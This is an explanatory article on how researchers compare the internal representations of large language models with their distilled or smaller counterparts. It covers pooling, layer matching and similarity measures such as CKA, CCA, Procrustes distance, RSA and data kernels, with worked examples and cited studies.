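# Comparing the internal representations of large language models and their smaller or distilled counterparts

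## Why outputs are not enough, and how the models' representations are obtained

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a large one, the teacher. A developer runs the teacher over a body of text, records the probability it assigns to each possible continuation, and adjusts the student until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. The student needs less computation and memory to run. DistilGPT-2, which appears in much of the research on this subject, has six layers and 82 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while its teacher, GPT-2, has twelve layers and 124 million parameters.

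Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its standard form in 2015. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each point in a text the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i that might come next, and a formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities favour the top candidate. For three tokens with scores 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, and about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 2. A higher temperature shows more clearly how the teacher ranks the unlikely answers, information that the correct answer alone does not contain. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) defines distillation as minimising the KL divergence between the teacher's softened probabilities p and the student's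 q. This divergence is Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), averaged over the training texts, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations* (Aguilar, Ling and colleagues, 2019) describes a common variant with a second, lightly weighted term that rewards the student for the correct answer.

Both terms depend only on outputs. To compute an output, a model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. A token's vector after a given layer is its representation, or embedding, at that layer. The length of the vectors is the model's width, which is 768 for both GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, and the number of layers is its depth. Standard distillation does not directly constrain these intermediate vectors.

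### The question

*Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (Dandapanthula, Podkopaev and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in its usual form. Given a large model φ, several smaller distilled models φ₁, …, φₚ, and a dataset of texts d₁, …, dₙ, the task is to find the small model whose representations of those texts best align with the large model's. The paper's example compares BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with 23 smaller versions of it.

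In this formulation, φ is a black box that turns a text into one vector. The researcher must choose which layer the vector comes from, how to represent many tokens with one vector, and what "align" means, and each choice can change which student ranks highest. "Align" can mean at least two things. A paired comparison uses the fact that the teacher's i-th vector and the student's i-th vector come from the same text. An unpaired comparison ignores this and measures only whether the two clouds of n points have the same overall shape. A student could do well on an unpaired comparison and badly on a paired one, because its cloud might have the right shape but with the texts in the wrong places.

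### Reasons for asking it

Comparing outputs would be much simpler, but two models with matching outputs do not necessarily have matching representations. Differing outputs are more informative. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the available measures, points out that if two models' outputs differ, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer explains the whole difference. The outputs may also match less closely than they appear to, because most competent models give the same answers on easy inputs and can differ only on unfamiliar material.

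Aguilar and colleagues raised this worry about distillation, warning that a student can match its teacher's probabilities closely while its internal representations differ considerably, and may then generalise less well. Studies of individual components partly support this worry. Haskins and Adams found that students of GPT-2, BERT and Llama-3.1-8B rely on fewer components than their teachers, combine several functions in one component and drop others. DistilGPT-2 writes fluent text, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) report in *What Survives Distillation?* that it lacks the mechanism GPT-2 uses to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

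Another reason to compare representations is that studying the inside of a large model is expensive, so researchers may want to study a small one instead. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from a model's internal vectors, on a student model. The result supports a safety claim about the teacher only if the teacher represents the concept in a corresponding way, which equal benchmark scores do not establish. There is some evidence that such findings can transfer. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports experiments in which steering vectors, directions in a model's internal space that go with particular behaviours, could keep their effect when moved from small models to large ones. This was done by learning an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) from one space to the other. The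 map is essential because a direction in the student's coordinates does not, on its own, correspond to any direction in the teacher's.

People who design distillation methods compare representations to see where a student differs from its teacher and what it might still be trained to match. *Latent-MOPD* (2026), which distills several teachers into one student through their internal vectors, compared a student of 1.5 billion parameters with six teachers, layer by layer, before any distillation. It used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how well two models agree on the similarities among the same texts. Teachers from the student's own family still scored between 0.89 and 0.93 at the last of 28 layers. In the three comparisons across families, the score fell to about 0.12 at layer 13, was high again by layer 21, and ended between 0.54 and 0.64. The paper used these scores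 to identify candidate layers for training, then tested the candidates by distilling. The results did not support simply picking the layers with the lowest scores.

### From texts to a matrix

The procedure starts with n texts, commonly one or two thousand. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used 1,000 short stories of 64 to 256 tokens each, and Wolfram and Schein (2025) used 2,048 texts from the web in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. Every model has to process the same texts. If each model wrote its own continuation, the comparison would also reflect differences in wording, so researchers studying generated text have one model write it and run the others on the result. The *Latent-MOPD* comparison, for example, used the student's responses throughout.

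The researcher then runs each model and saves the vectors from a chosen layer. Even "the last layer" can be ambiguous, because models of this type rescale their vectors in a final normalisation step before computing scores. *Latent-MOPD* measures similarity before that step, although its training targets the vectors after it.

A text of m tokens now has m vectors, h₁ to hₘ, each of width d. Reducing them to one vector is called pooling, and there are several ways to do it:

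- **Mean over tokens.** The text's vector is (1/m) Σₜ hₜ. The sum leaves out the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long.
- **First token.** BERT and its relatives put a special marker at the start of each text. Every token in these models can draw on every other, so the marker's vector can serve as a summary of the whole, and Aguilar and colleagues compare teacher and student on it.
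- **Last token.** In GPT-style models a token can draw only on the tokens before it. The first token's vector therefore contains nothing about the rest of the text, while the last token's vector can reflect all of it.
- **Maximum over tokens.** Each dimension takes its largest value anywhere in the text. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, this strengthens signals that are active in only a few tokens, which a mean would dilute, at the price of more sensitivity to outliers.

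The same rules work on text that a model generates. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) applies the mean and last-token rules to 128-token continuations and leaves out the prompt's vectors.

Most, but not all, of the evidence on which rule is best favours the mean. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), mean and maximum pooling behaved alike across model families, while last-token pooling could be unstable and dependent on the model. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), averaging gave the most consistent results for the meanings of single words and short phrases across eight models. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports similar patterns from last-token vectors and from averages, but with a weaker signal from the last token. However, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from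 LLM Activations* found the last token best for spotting environmental content in company-related text, and the maximum best for social and governance content. All of these tests measure how well a pooled vector serves some task, and none shows which rule gives the most accurate ranking of students against a teacher. A careful study would therefore use the mean by default and check that the ranking stays the same under other rules.

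Stacking the pooled vectors gives one matrix per model. The teacher's matrix, X, has n rows and d columns, and the student's, Y, has n rows and d′ columns. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same text. Researchers can also skip pooling and give every token its own row, but then both models must split the text into the same tokens. This yields far more rows and keeps information about word order.

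### Why nobody simply subtracts one matrix from the other

X − Y is undefined if the two representations have different widths. Even when the widths match, the size of X − Y is usually meaningless because the axes are arbitrary.

Two texts and two dimensions are enough to show this. Let the teacher's vectors be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and rotate both by 90 degrees to get a student with vectors (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Each student vector is √2 away from its counterpart, which is more than the length of either vector. Yet within each model both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, so the two models place the texts in the same relation to each other. Such a difference carries no information in a language model, because the architecture gives no individual dimension a meaning of its own. As *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues,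 2023) explains, one could rotate all the internal vectors, apply the same rotation to the weight matrices that write to them, and have an equivalent model.

Some students can be compared with their teacher directly because they begin as copies of some of its layers, at full width, and so start with the same axes. Aguilar and colleagues built a six-layer student by copying every second layer of BERT, and could then compare its vectors with BERT's by the cosine of the angle between them. DistilGPT-2 also began as a copy of alternate teacher layers. A student that is narrower or starts from random weights doesn't share the teacher's axes, so its vectors can't be compared this way.

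Researchers have three ways to handle vectors of different widths. The simplest is to pad the shorter vectors with zeros at the end until the widths match, as Dandapanthula and colleagues do to bring every small BERT up to 768 dimensions. Padding doesn't change the vectors' lengths or the angles between them. It also doesn't correct for rotation between the two models' representations, so it helps only with a measure that searches over rotations or is unaffected by them.

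A learned projection deals with both difficulties. The researcher fits a matrix W and a shift b to bring YW + b as close as possible to X, then measures the remaining error. With 1,000 texts and a student at least 1,000 dimensions wide, a linear map can generally reproduce the teacher's vectors exactly, whatever they are, so a low error on those texts is not evidence that the two models' representations are similar. The researcher therefore has to measure the error on texts that were not used to fit the map.

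The remaining method compares similarities between texts instead of coordinates. The matrix K = XXᵀ has n rows and n columns, and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the teacher's vectors for texts i and j. The student's matrix L = YYᵀ has the same size whatever the student's width. Rotating either model's vectors leaves its matrix unchanged, because QQᵀ is the identity for any rotation Q, so (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. K and L can therefore be compared entry by entry. The method requires row i of X and row i of Y to represent the same text, and the number of entries in each matrix grows with the square of the number of texts (a million entries for 1,000 texts).

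All three depend on a decision about which differences to treat as trivial. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists the usual candidates: the order of the dimensions, rotations and reflections, a uniform change of scale, a constant shift, and, more permissively, any invertible linear map. The right choice varies. For example, ignoring rotations would be a mistake for word vectors with axes designed to run from "dark" to "bright". Constant shifts are a borderline case for language models because they can alter the output of some final layers but are harmless in others. The study of language models therefore includes both comparisons that ignore shifts and comparisons that do not. The choice also affects which pooling method is suitable. Rotating a set of vectors rotates their mean in the same way, but the maximum in each dimension depends on the axes, so maximum pooling is hard to reconcile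 with treating the axes as arbitrary.

### Which layer to set against which

The layers of a twelve-layer teacher and a six-layer student have no natural one-to-one correspondence. Matching by index, which compares layer 3 with layer 3, is reasonable for models of equal depth, but here it compares the student's last layer with a layer halfway through the teacher. Proportional matching pairs layers at the same relative depth, so the student's last layer is compared with the teacher's last layer. For GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, switching from index to proportional matching more than doubles the CKA score at the student's last layer.

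Proportional matching can pair layers in more than one way. Faumi and Sumanathilaka number layers from zero and match student layer d to teacher layer d × 11/5, rounded down, which pairs student layers 3 and 4 with teacher layers 6 and 8. However, their list of pairs for the CKA scores pairs them with teacher layers 7 and 9, as rounding to the nearest whole number would. Aguilar and colleagues replace every two teacher layers with one student layer, which they match to the upper of the two.

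The best evidence for matching layers by relative depth comes from models with no teacher in common. Wolfram and Schein took 24 open models from five developers, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and compared every layer of each with every layer of the others. They scored each pair of layers by the share of a text's ten nearest neighbours that the two layers had in common. For one web page about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest texts out of 2,047; two random sets of ten would share about 0.05 on average. Layer 30 of the same Llama model shared no neighbours with its own layer 10, but six with layer 40 of Gemma. For every pair of models, layers at similar relative depths matched best. Comparing badly chosen layers can therefore make a faithful student look unlike its teacher, since two layers of one model may differ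 more than corresponding layers of models from different companies.

Another option is to score every pair of layers and report the highest score, rather than match layers by a rule. GPT-2 has 12 layers and DistilGPT-2 has 6, which gives 72 pairs. This protects against a bad match, but the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and a deeper student has more pairs, and so more chances of a high score, than a shallow one.

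### How the dataset and the tokenizer change the answer

Every score of this kind depends on the texts used to compare the two models. Klabunde and colleagues compared eleven models of about 7 billion parameters on commonsense questions and again on programming tasks. The order of model pairs from most to least similar differed between the two datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-J was unremarkable on the commonsense questions but stood out from the other models on code. Some of this variation is to be expected from models trained on different amounts of code. Still, the student that best matches its teacher on news articles may not be the best match on programs.

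The choice of texts can also hide a difference between two models. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes an experiment on image models in which two features, such as hair and eyes, nearly always occur together. One model may use only the hair and the other only the eyes, yet CKA will rate them as similar because both features sort those images in the same way. The similarity dropped sharply on synthetic images that removed this correlation. In another experiment in the survey, two random, untrained networks scored as more alike than two networks trained for the same task, because their representations preserved similarities among the inputs. A dataset for comparing teacher and student should therefore include texts on which the two could plausibly differ.

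Models are harder to compare when their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ. If one model splits a sentence into nine tokens and another into twelve, their token vectors no longer correspond row by row. Klabunde and colleagues avoided this by using only the final token's vector at the last layer. Each model uses that vector to predict the next token, so they reasoned that it should have a similar meaning in all of them. Averaging over tokens also gives one row per text, but a word that one tokenizer splits into four tokens then has more weight in that model's average. Standard distillation mostly avoids the problem because it compares the teacher's and student's probabilities token by token, which requires a shared vocabulary, but the problem returns when the comparison includes small models from other sources.

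### Kinds of evidence, and what each can answer

Paired scores computed from these matrices, such as CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap, measure how closely the teacher and student match in which texts they represent as similar. An unpaired distance compares the shapes of their clouds of points and can be used when no pairing exists. Both kinds of measure are hard to interpret without a baseline, because wide vectors, small samples and searches over layers can all raise the scores of unrelated models. Shuffling the pairing of the texts shows how high a paired score can get by chance. Researchers must test separately whether high scores go with similar behaviour, by measuring both on the same models.

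Mathematical results can show what equal outputs guarantee about representations, under stated assumptions. To find out whether a student computes its answers the way its teacher does, researchers have to alter or remove a component and observe the effect on the output. They can use learned translations to test whether vectors from one model still work in the other, which is the evidence most needed by anyone hoping to reuse a probe or a steering vector. Designers who want to know whether a student that more closely resembles its teacher internally is a better student can run training experiments that penalise internal mismatch.

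## Measures that compare two models text by text

A paired measure turns the teacher's matrix X and the student's matrix Y into a single score. The common measures differ mainly in which changes to the student leave the score unchanged. An example small enough to work by hand shows how much this difference affects the score.

In a simple example, a teacher model represents four texts as vectors: praise of a football team is (3, 1), criticism of the team is (3, −1), praise of a bank is (−3, 1) and criticism of the bank is (−3, −1). The first coordinate separates the topics, and the second separates praise from criticism. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 36 and those of the second to 4, so topic accounts for 90% of the variance and tone for 10%. Two student models have one dimension each. Student A keeps only topic, representing the four texts as 1, 1, −1 and −1. Student B keeps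 only tone, representing them as 1, −1, 1 and −1.

### Linear CKA

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts CKA among the most widely used measures of this kind. Its linear version compares the inner-product matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The researcher first subtracts from each column of X and Y its mean over the texts, so that a constant shift of either model has no effect. (The columns in the example already have mean zero.) CKA is then the cosine of the angle between K and L, with each matrix read as one long list of n² numbers:

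CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The form on the right gives the same number and takes less computation when there are more texts than dimensions.

In the example, the first row of the teacher's K is 10, 8, −8, −10. The first row of L is 1, 1, −1, −1 for student A and 1, −1, 1, −1 for student B. Multiplying the teacher's row by each student's row, entry by entry, and adding the products gives 36 for A and 4 for B. The other three rows give the same sums, so the totals are 144 and 16. Dividing both by 4√1312, or about 144.9, gives a CKA of 0.994 for student A and 0.110 for student B.

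Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, who proposed CKA for comparing neural networks, also rewrote it in a form that explains these scores. A model's principal components are the directions in which its vectors vary, in order from most variance to least. Let λᵢ be the variance of the teacher's i-th component (up to a constant factor), and let uᵢ be the texts' positions along it, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same quantities for the student. Then

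CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

The measure weights each agreement between a teacher component and a student component in proportion to the variance of both. Student A, which represents only topic, scores 36/√(36² + 4²) ≈ 0.99, and a student that represents only tone scores 4/√(36² + 4²) ≈ 0.11. Student A's score is almost perfect even though its vectors do not distinguish praise from criticism.

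The weighting can also penalise a student that has lost neither of the teacher's distinctions. Student C has the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A linear probe could read off either distinction, but the two have equal variance, so its CKA is 0.781, well below student A's. A student that copied the teacher's topic coordinate once and its tone coordinate nine times would also score 0.781. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that raw linear CKA reacts to unequal scaling, duplication and redundant features, so two networks that correspond exactly apart from such differences can still fail to get a high score.

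The effect is large in real language models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They could delete 97% of the components before the representation was further from the original, as measured by linear CKA, than two BERT models with different random starting weights typically are from each other. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

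Removing the largest component, by contrast, can lower CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only that component from artificial data whose component sizes follow a power law, and CKA fell from 1 to 0.273. This sensitivity matters for language models because a few of their dimensions can have very large values. Klabunde and colleagues warn that such dimensions can hide differences in all the others when a measure relies on cosine similarity. The warning also applies to CKA, because centring removes the large means of these dimensions but not their large variances.

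CKA can still reveal unexpected differences between models. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, applied it to Pythia, a family of models that differ in width and depth. The early layers of the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters closely resembled those of the 6.9-billion model, and their middle layers were also fairly similar to its middle layers. But the middle layers of the 2.8-billion model scored low against every other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters, although its benchmark results were not unusual. Some details of its architecture also depart from the family's trend. These models are not teachers and students, but the result suggests that the student closest in size to its teacher may not have the most similar representations. CKA alone cannot show whether the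 2.8-billion model differs in many directions or in a few with high variance.

Researchers can replace the inner products in K and L with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. The usual alternative is exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring texts and close to 0 for distant ones. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on which texts are close together. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance and got results mostly similar to those of linear CKA.

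### CCA and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives students A, B and C the same perfect score. It looks for a weighted sum of the teacher's coordinates and a weighted sum of the student's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible over the texts. It then looks for further pairs of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until there are as many pairs as the narrower model has dimensions:

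ρᵢ = max corr(Xaᵢ, Ybᵢ),  CCA(X, Y) = (1/p) Σᵢ ρᵢ

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the weights, and p is the smaller of the two widths. Some researchers average ρᵢ² instead. For student A, the teacher weights (1, 0) give the values 3, 3, −3, −3, which correlate perfectly with the student's 1, 1, −1, −1. For student B, the teacher weights (0, 1) also give a perfect correlation. In CCA, the mean of ρᵢ² equals Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²/p, which is the CKA formula without the variances.

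CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of a representation, even one that stretches one direction a thousandfold. Kornblith and colleagues attribute an argument for this invariance to *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017). If a layer's output goes straight into a weight matrix, changing that matrix can undo any invertible map, just as it can undo a rotation.

Kornblith and colleagues reply that stretching affects training, because gradient descent (the standard training procedure) learns fastest along directions of high variance. They also observe that networks with different random starting weights develop similar large components. The amount of variance associated with a distinction is therefore consistent between training runs, and CCA discards this information.

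They also prove that a measure that ignores invertible linear maps must give the same score to all models that are at least as wide as the number of texts, provided each model's text vectors are linearly independent. As with the learned projections described earlier, a linear map can then fit any target. The one or two thousand texts typical of these studies are therefore too few for applying CCA to a model with 4,096 dimensions.

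SVCCA, designed by Raghu and colleagues to be more robust than CCA, discards each model's smallest principal components before applying CCA. It keeps enough of the largest components to account for a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%. In the example, this keeps both of the teacher's components, and students A and B still tie at 1. A threshold of 80% would keep only the teacher's topic component, and the scores would become 1 for A and 0 for B. The result can thus depend entirely on the threshold. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out that SVCCA, unlike CCA, is also not invariant to every invertible linear map, because stretching a direction can change which components are kept.

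Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted average of all the correlations, Σαᵢρᵢ/Σαᵢ. The weight αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ| is large when hᵢ = Xaᵢ, the texts' values along the i-th direction, overlaps strongly with the columns xⱼ of the original matrix. With a one-dimensional student there is only one correlation to average, so A and B tie again. The weights come from one of the two models, so exchanging teacher and student can change the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) instead defines αᵢ as the sum of the absolute values in hᵢ, following the code released with the method, so PWCCA scores from different papers may not be comparable.

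Linear regression, which is closely related to CCA, does distinguish the students. Its score is the share of one model's variance that a linear map from the other model can explain. A linear map from student A explains 90% of the variance in the teacher's vectors, and one from student B explains 10%. A linear map from the teacher explains all of the variance in either student's vectors. Running the regression in both directions therefore shows which model lacks something that the other has.

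Kornblith and colleagues tested these measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, each trained from different random weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same position, as it should be. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression, at most 15.1% for SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and at most 10.6% for CCA.

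This result strongly favored CKA, but its advantage over the other measures was less clear for language. The same paper repeated the test on Transformer translation models, using 75,804 token vectors. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Every measure did reasonably well. The vectors could come from any of four points in a layer, and at three of them linear CKA did worse than the mean of ρᵢ². At one of those three, linear CKA scored 73.6% and the mean of ρᵢ² scored 95.2%. CCA had enough data in this test because there were far more vectors than dimensions.

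Ding and colleagues found a more serious weakness in PWCCA. They compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. PWCCA measured a greater distance between layer 7 of one model and layer 7 of the other than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same model. They attribute this to noise from the random starting weights, which mainly affects unimportant components that CCA-based measures may weight too heavily. A student trained from new random weights could seem unlike its teacher for the same reason.

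### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. It finds the rotation Q that brings the student's vectors closest to the teacher's and measures what remains:

d²(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖₊

The minimum is over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I, and ‖·‖₊ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes). A standard decomposition of XᵀY gives the best rotation Q without a search. If the models differ in width, researchers pad the narrower model's matrix with zeros. They usually centre both matrices and scale each to a Frobenius norm of 1, which puts d² between 0 and 2, where 0 is a perfect match.

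In the example, d² is 0.103 for student A and 1.368 for student B. The ranking is the same as CKA's, but student A's loss is easier to see. After scaling, ‖XᵀY‖₊ measures agreement, and it is 0.949 for student A, compared with a CKA of 0.994. CKA's numerator uses the squares of the singular values, so small components count for even less.

Suppose a teacher's representation has two principal components, the second with ε times the variance of the first, and the student keeps only the first. CKA is then 1/√(1 + ε²), or about 1 − ε²/2, while the Procrustes agreement is 1/√(1 + ε), or about 1 − ε/2. For ε = 0.01, CKA is 0.99995 and the Procrustes agreement is 0.995. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves more generally that changing one principal component affects CKA in proportion to the square of its variance, and the Procrustes agreement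 in proportion to the variance itself.

The results for BERT match this prediction. In the deletion test, PWCCA detected the damage first, when about 55% of the components had been deleted and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 75%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85% deletion and 70% accuracy, and CKA at 97% and 63%. In the test with different random weights, Procrustes distance ranked between CKA and PWCCA. CKA could distinguish a matching layer in another network from layers in the same network that were three layers away, while Procrustes distance could do so only when they were four or five layers away.

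Procrustes distance still ranks student A above student C, whose d² is 0.211. When two models have the same components in different sizes, d² is the sum of the squared differences between those sizes, and C's equal weighting adds more to d² than A's missing distinction does. The search for the best rotation is also a kind of fitting. Klabunde and colleagues, who had fewer texts than dimensions, caution that this search may have made their models look more alike than they are.

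### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain areas, individuals and species. Like CKA, it compares relations between texts, but it uses only their order. The researcher chooses a distance δ, computes it for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of texts in each model, and takes the Spearman correlation of the two lists, which is the ordinary correlation of their ranks:

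RSA(X, Y) = corr(rank δ(xᵢ, xⱼ), rank δ(yᵢ, yⱼ)), over all pairs i < j

The teacher places texts on the same topic a Euclidean distance of 2 apart, texts that share only their tone 6 apart, and texts that share neither 6.3 apart. Student A places texts on the same topic 0 apart and all other pairs 2 apart. Its distances never reverse the teacher's order, but they tie some pairs that the teacher separates, so their rank correlation with the teacher's distances is 0.866. Student B places texts with the same tone 0 apart and all other pairs 2 apart, which gives a rank correlation of exactly 0.

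RSA uses only the ranks of the distances, so stretching that preserves their order doesn't change the result. The effect of other transformations depends on the distance measure δ. Rotations change neither Euclidean nor cosine distance, while shifts can change only cosine distance.

Student C also scores 0.866, although its score reflects both of the teacher's distinctions and student A's reflects only one. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) likewise object that geometric scores in general can show that two models agree but not why. Their alternative describes each of 7,700 generated sentences by twelve linguistic features, such as the type of relative clause and the frequency of certain words. For each layer, it learns weights for differences in these features that predict which sentences the model puts far apart. It then shuffles one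 feature at a time and takes the fall in the rank correlation as that feature's importance.

Across 43 language models, release date and model family explained the similarity between these profiles better than the number of parameters did. This is mildly encouraging for studying a small model in place of a larger one from the same family. The features explain only part of the geometry, though. The predicted and actual distances had a rank correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 in the middle layers and about 0.2 in the earliest and latest ones.

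### Mutual nearest neighbours

The mutual nearest neighbours score leaves out most of the distances as well. For each text i, let N_X(i) be the set of its k nearest texts in the teacher and N_Y(i) the same set in the student. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mKNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

With k = 1, the two football texts are nearest neighbours in the teacher, and so are the two bank texts. Student A has the same pairs and scores 1. In student B, the two texts of praise are nearest neighbours, as are the two of criticism, so it scores 0. In student C, every text has two equally near neighbours, so the score depends on how the software breaks ties.

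Student A's perfect score shows that this measure can also miss a lost distinction, though here mainly because the dataset has only four texts. If each were replaced by a hundred slightly different texts, a text's ten nearest neighbours in the teacher would all share its topic and tone. In student A, about half of the ten would have a different tone, so the score would fall sharply while CKA stayed near 0.994. In a large enough collection, neighbours reflect fine distinctions that contribute little to the total variance.

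The mutual nearest neighbours score depends only on which texts are neighbours, so it would not change if, for example, a student moved all the football texts much further from the bank texts but each text kept the same neighbours. Published scores are not always directly comparable, because Klabunde and colleagues use the related Jaccard score, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct texts in the two sets combined. If two models share seven of ten neighbours, the mutual nearest neighbours score is 0.7 and the Jaccard score is 7/13, or 0.54.

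| Measure | Changes that it ignores | Best score | A: topic only | B: tone only | C: both, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.994 | 0.110 | 0.781 |
| CCA | Shift, any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes (d², centred and scaled) | Rotation, shift, uniform scaling | 0 | 0.103 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| RSA (Euclidean) | Anything that preserves the order of all distances | 1 | 0.866 | 0 | 0.866 |
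| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | Anything that preserves each text's neighbours | 1 | 1 | 0 | Tied |

Such disagreements also occur with real language models. Klabunde and colleagues compared their eleven models with four measures, all unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling. On commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the measures' results was still only 0.35. Falcon stood out by Procrustes distance and by shared neighbours, while GPT-J and OPT stood out by the other two measures. On programming tasks, the average correlation was 0.65.

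### Data kernels: which texts differ

A developer cannot tell from a single score which texts the student represents differently from the teacher. The share of common neighbours can be computed for each text, but a low share is hard to interpret without knowing what share would arise by chance. Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe (2023) developed a statistical test for this purpose in *Comparing Foundation Models using Data Kernels*.

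The method first turns each model into a graph in which each document is a point. Document i has a link to document j if the inner product of their vectors is among the k largest for i. The table of links, with 1 for a link and 0 for none, is the model's data kernel. Because the graph contains no coordinates, the method can compare models of different widths. When vectors differ greatly in length, though, the largest inner product does not always belong to the nearest text.

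The next step treats the graph as the outcome of a random process. Each document has a hidden position zᵢ, and the probability of a link between documents i and j is the inner product zᵢ · zⱼ. A matrix decomposition of the graph estimates these positions only up to a rotation, so positions estimated from each graph separately are not comparable. The method therefore embeds both graphs together by decomposing a single matrix with 2n rows and 2n columns. This matrix has the teacher's graph G₁ in the upper left corner, the student's graph G₂ in the lower right, and their average (G₁ + G₂)/2 in the other two. The decomposition gives every document two positions in one shared space, one for each model. The distance between them measures how differently the models place that document.

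To find out how large a distance is surprising, the method uses a bootstrap, a simulation based on the data themselves:

1. Estimate the hidden positions from the first model's graph alone.
2. Generate a random graph from those positions, and embed it together with the original graph.
3. Record how far apart each document's two positions are. Any distance here is due to chance, since both graphs come from the same positions.
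4. Repeat this many times to get a range of chance distances for each document.
5. Compare each document's distance between the two real models with its own range. The p-value is the share of chance distances that are larger.

A small p-value for a document is evidence that the two models represent it differently. With 10,000 documents, a threshold of 0.05 would flag about 500 by chance, so patterns across groups of documents are more informative than individual results.

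Duderstadt and colleagues tested the method on a difference they had created. They trained one BERT model on all 14 classes of DBPedia14, a collection of encyclopedia texts with 40,000 training examples per class, and another on every class except plants. They adjusted the amount of text so that both models saw the same number of tokens. The two models reached similar final losses, so the losses gave little sign of the difference. They then built both graphs from 10,000 documents that neither model had seen in training, with k = 64.

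The p-values were clearly lower for plant articles than for other classes. They were also somewhat low for animals and natural places, although both models had trained on these classes. The researchers conclude that the first model had used what it learned from plant articles to represent related subjects. A gap in a distilled student's training texts may therefore alter its representations well beyond the missing subject.

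The simulation reproduces the randomness of the graphs but not the variation between two training runs, so a low p-value does not by itself show that the missing articles caused the difference. The stronger evidence is that the low values were concentrated in plants and related classes.

The same joint embedding can produce a map of many models. For each pair of models, the researcher subtracts one set of positions from the other and takes the largest singular value of the difference as the distance between the models. Multidimensional scaling then converts the table of distances into coordinates, giving each model a point on the map. Duderstadt and colleagues did this for seven BERT models trained on different mixtures of texts about educational institutions, artists and plants. The map approximately recovered the triangle formed by the mixtures, although the method used no information about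 the training data. A model's distance from the one trained only on texts about educational institutions also closely tracked how well it predicted such texts and how often classifiers built on the two models agreed (R² above 0.8 for both). Seven small models are limited evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that all their experiments were highly controlled.

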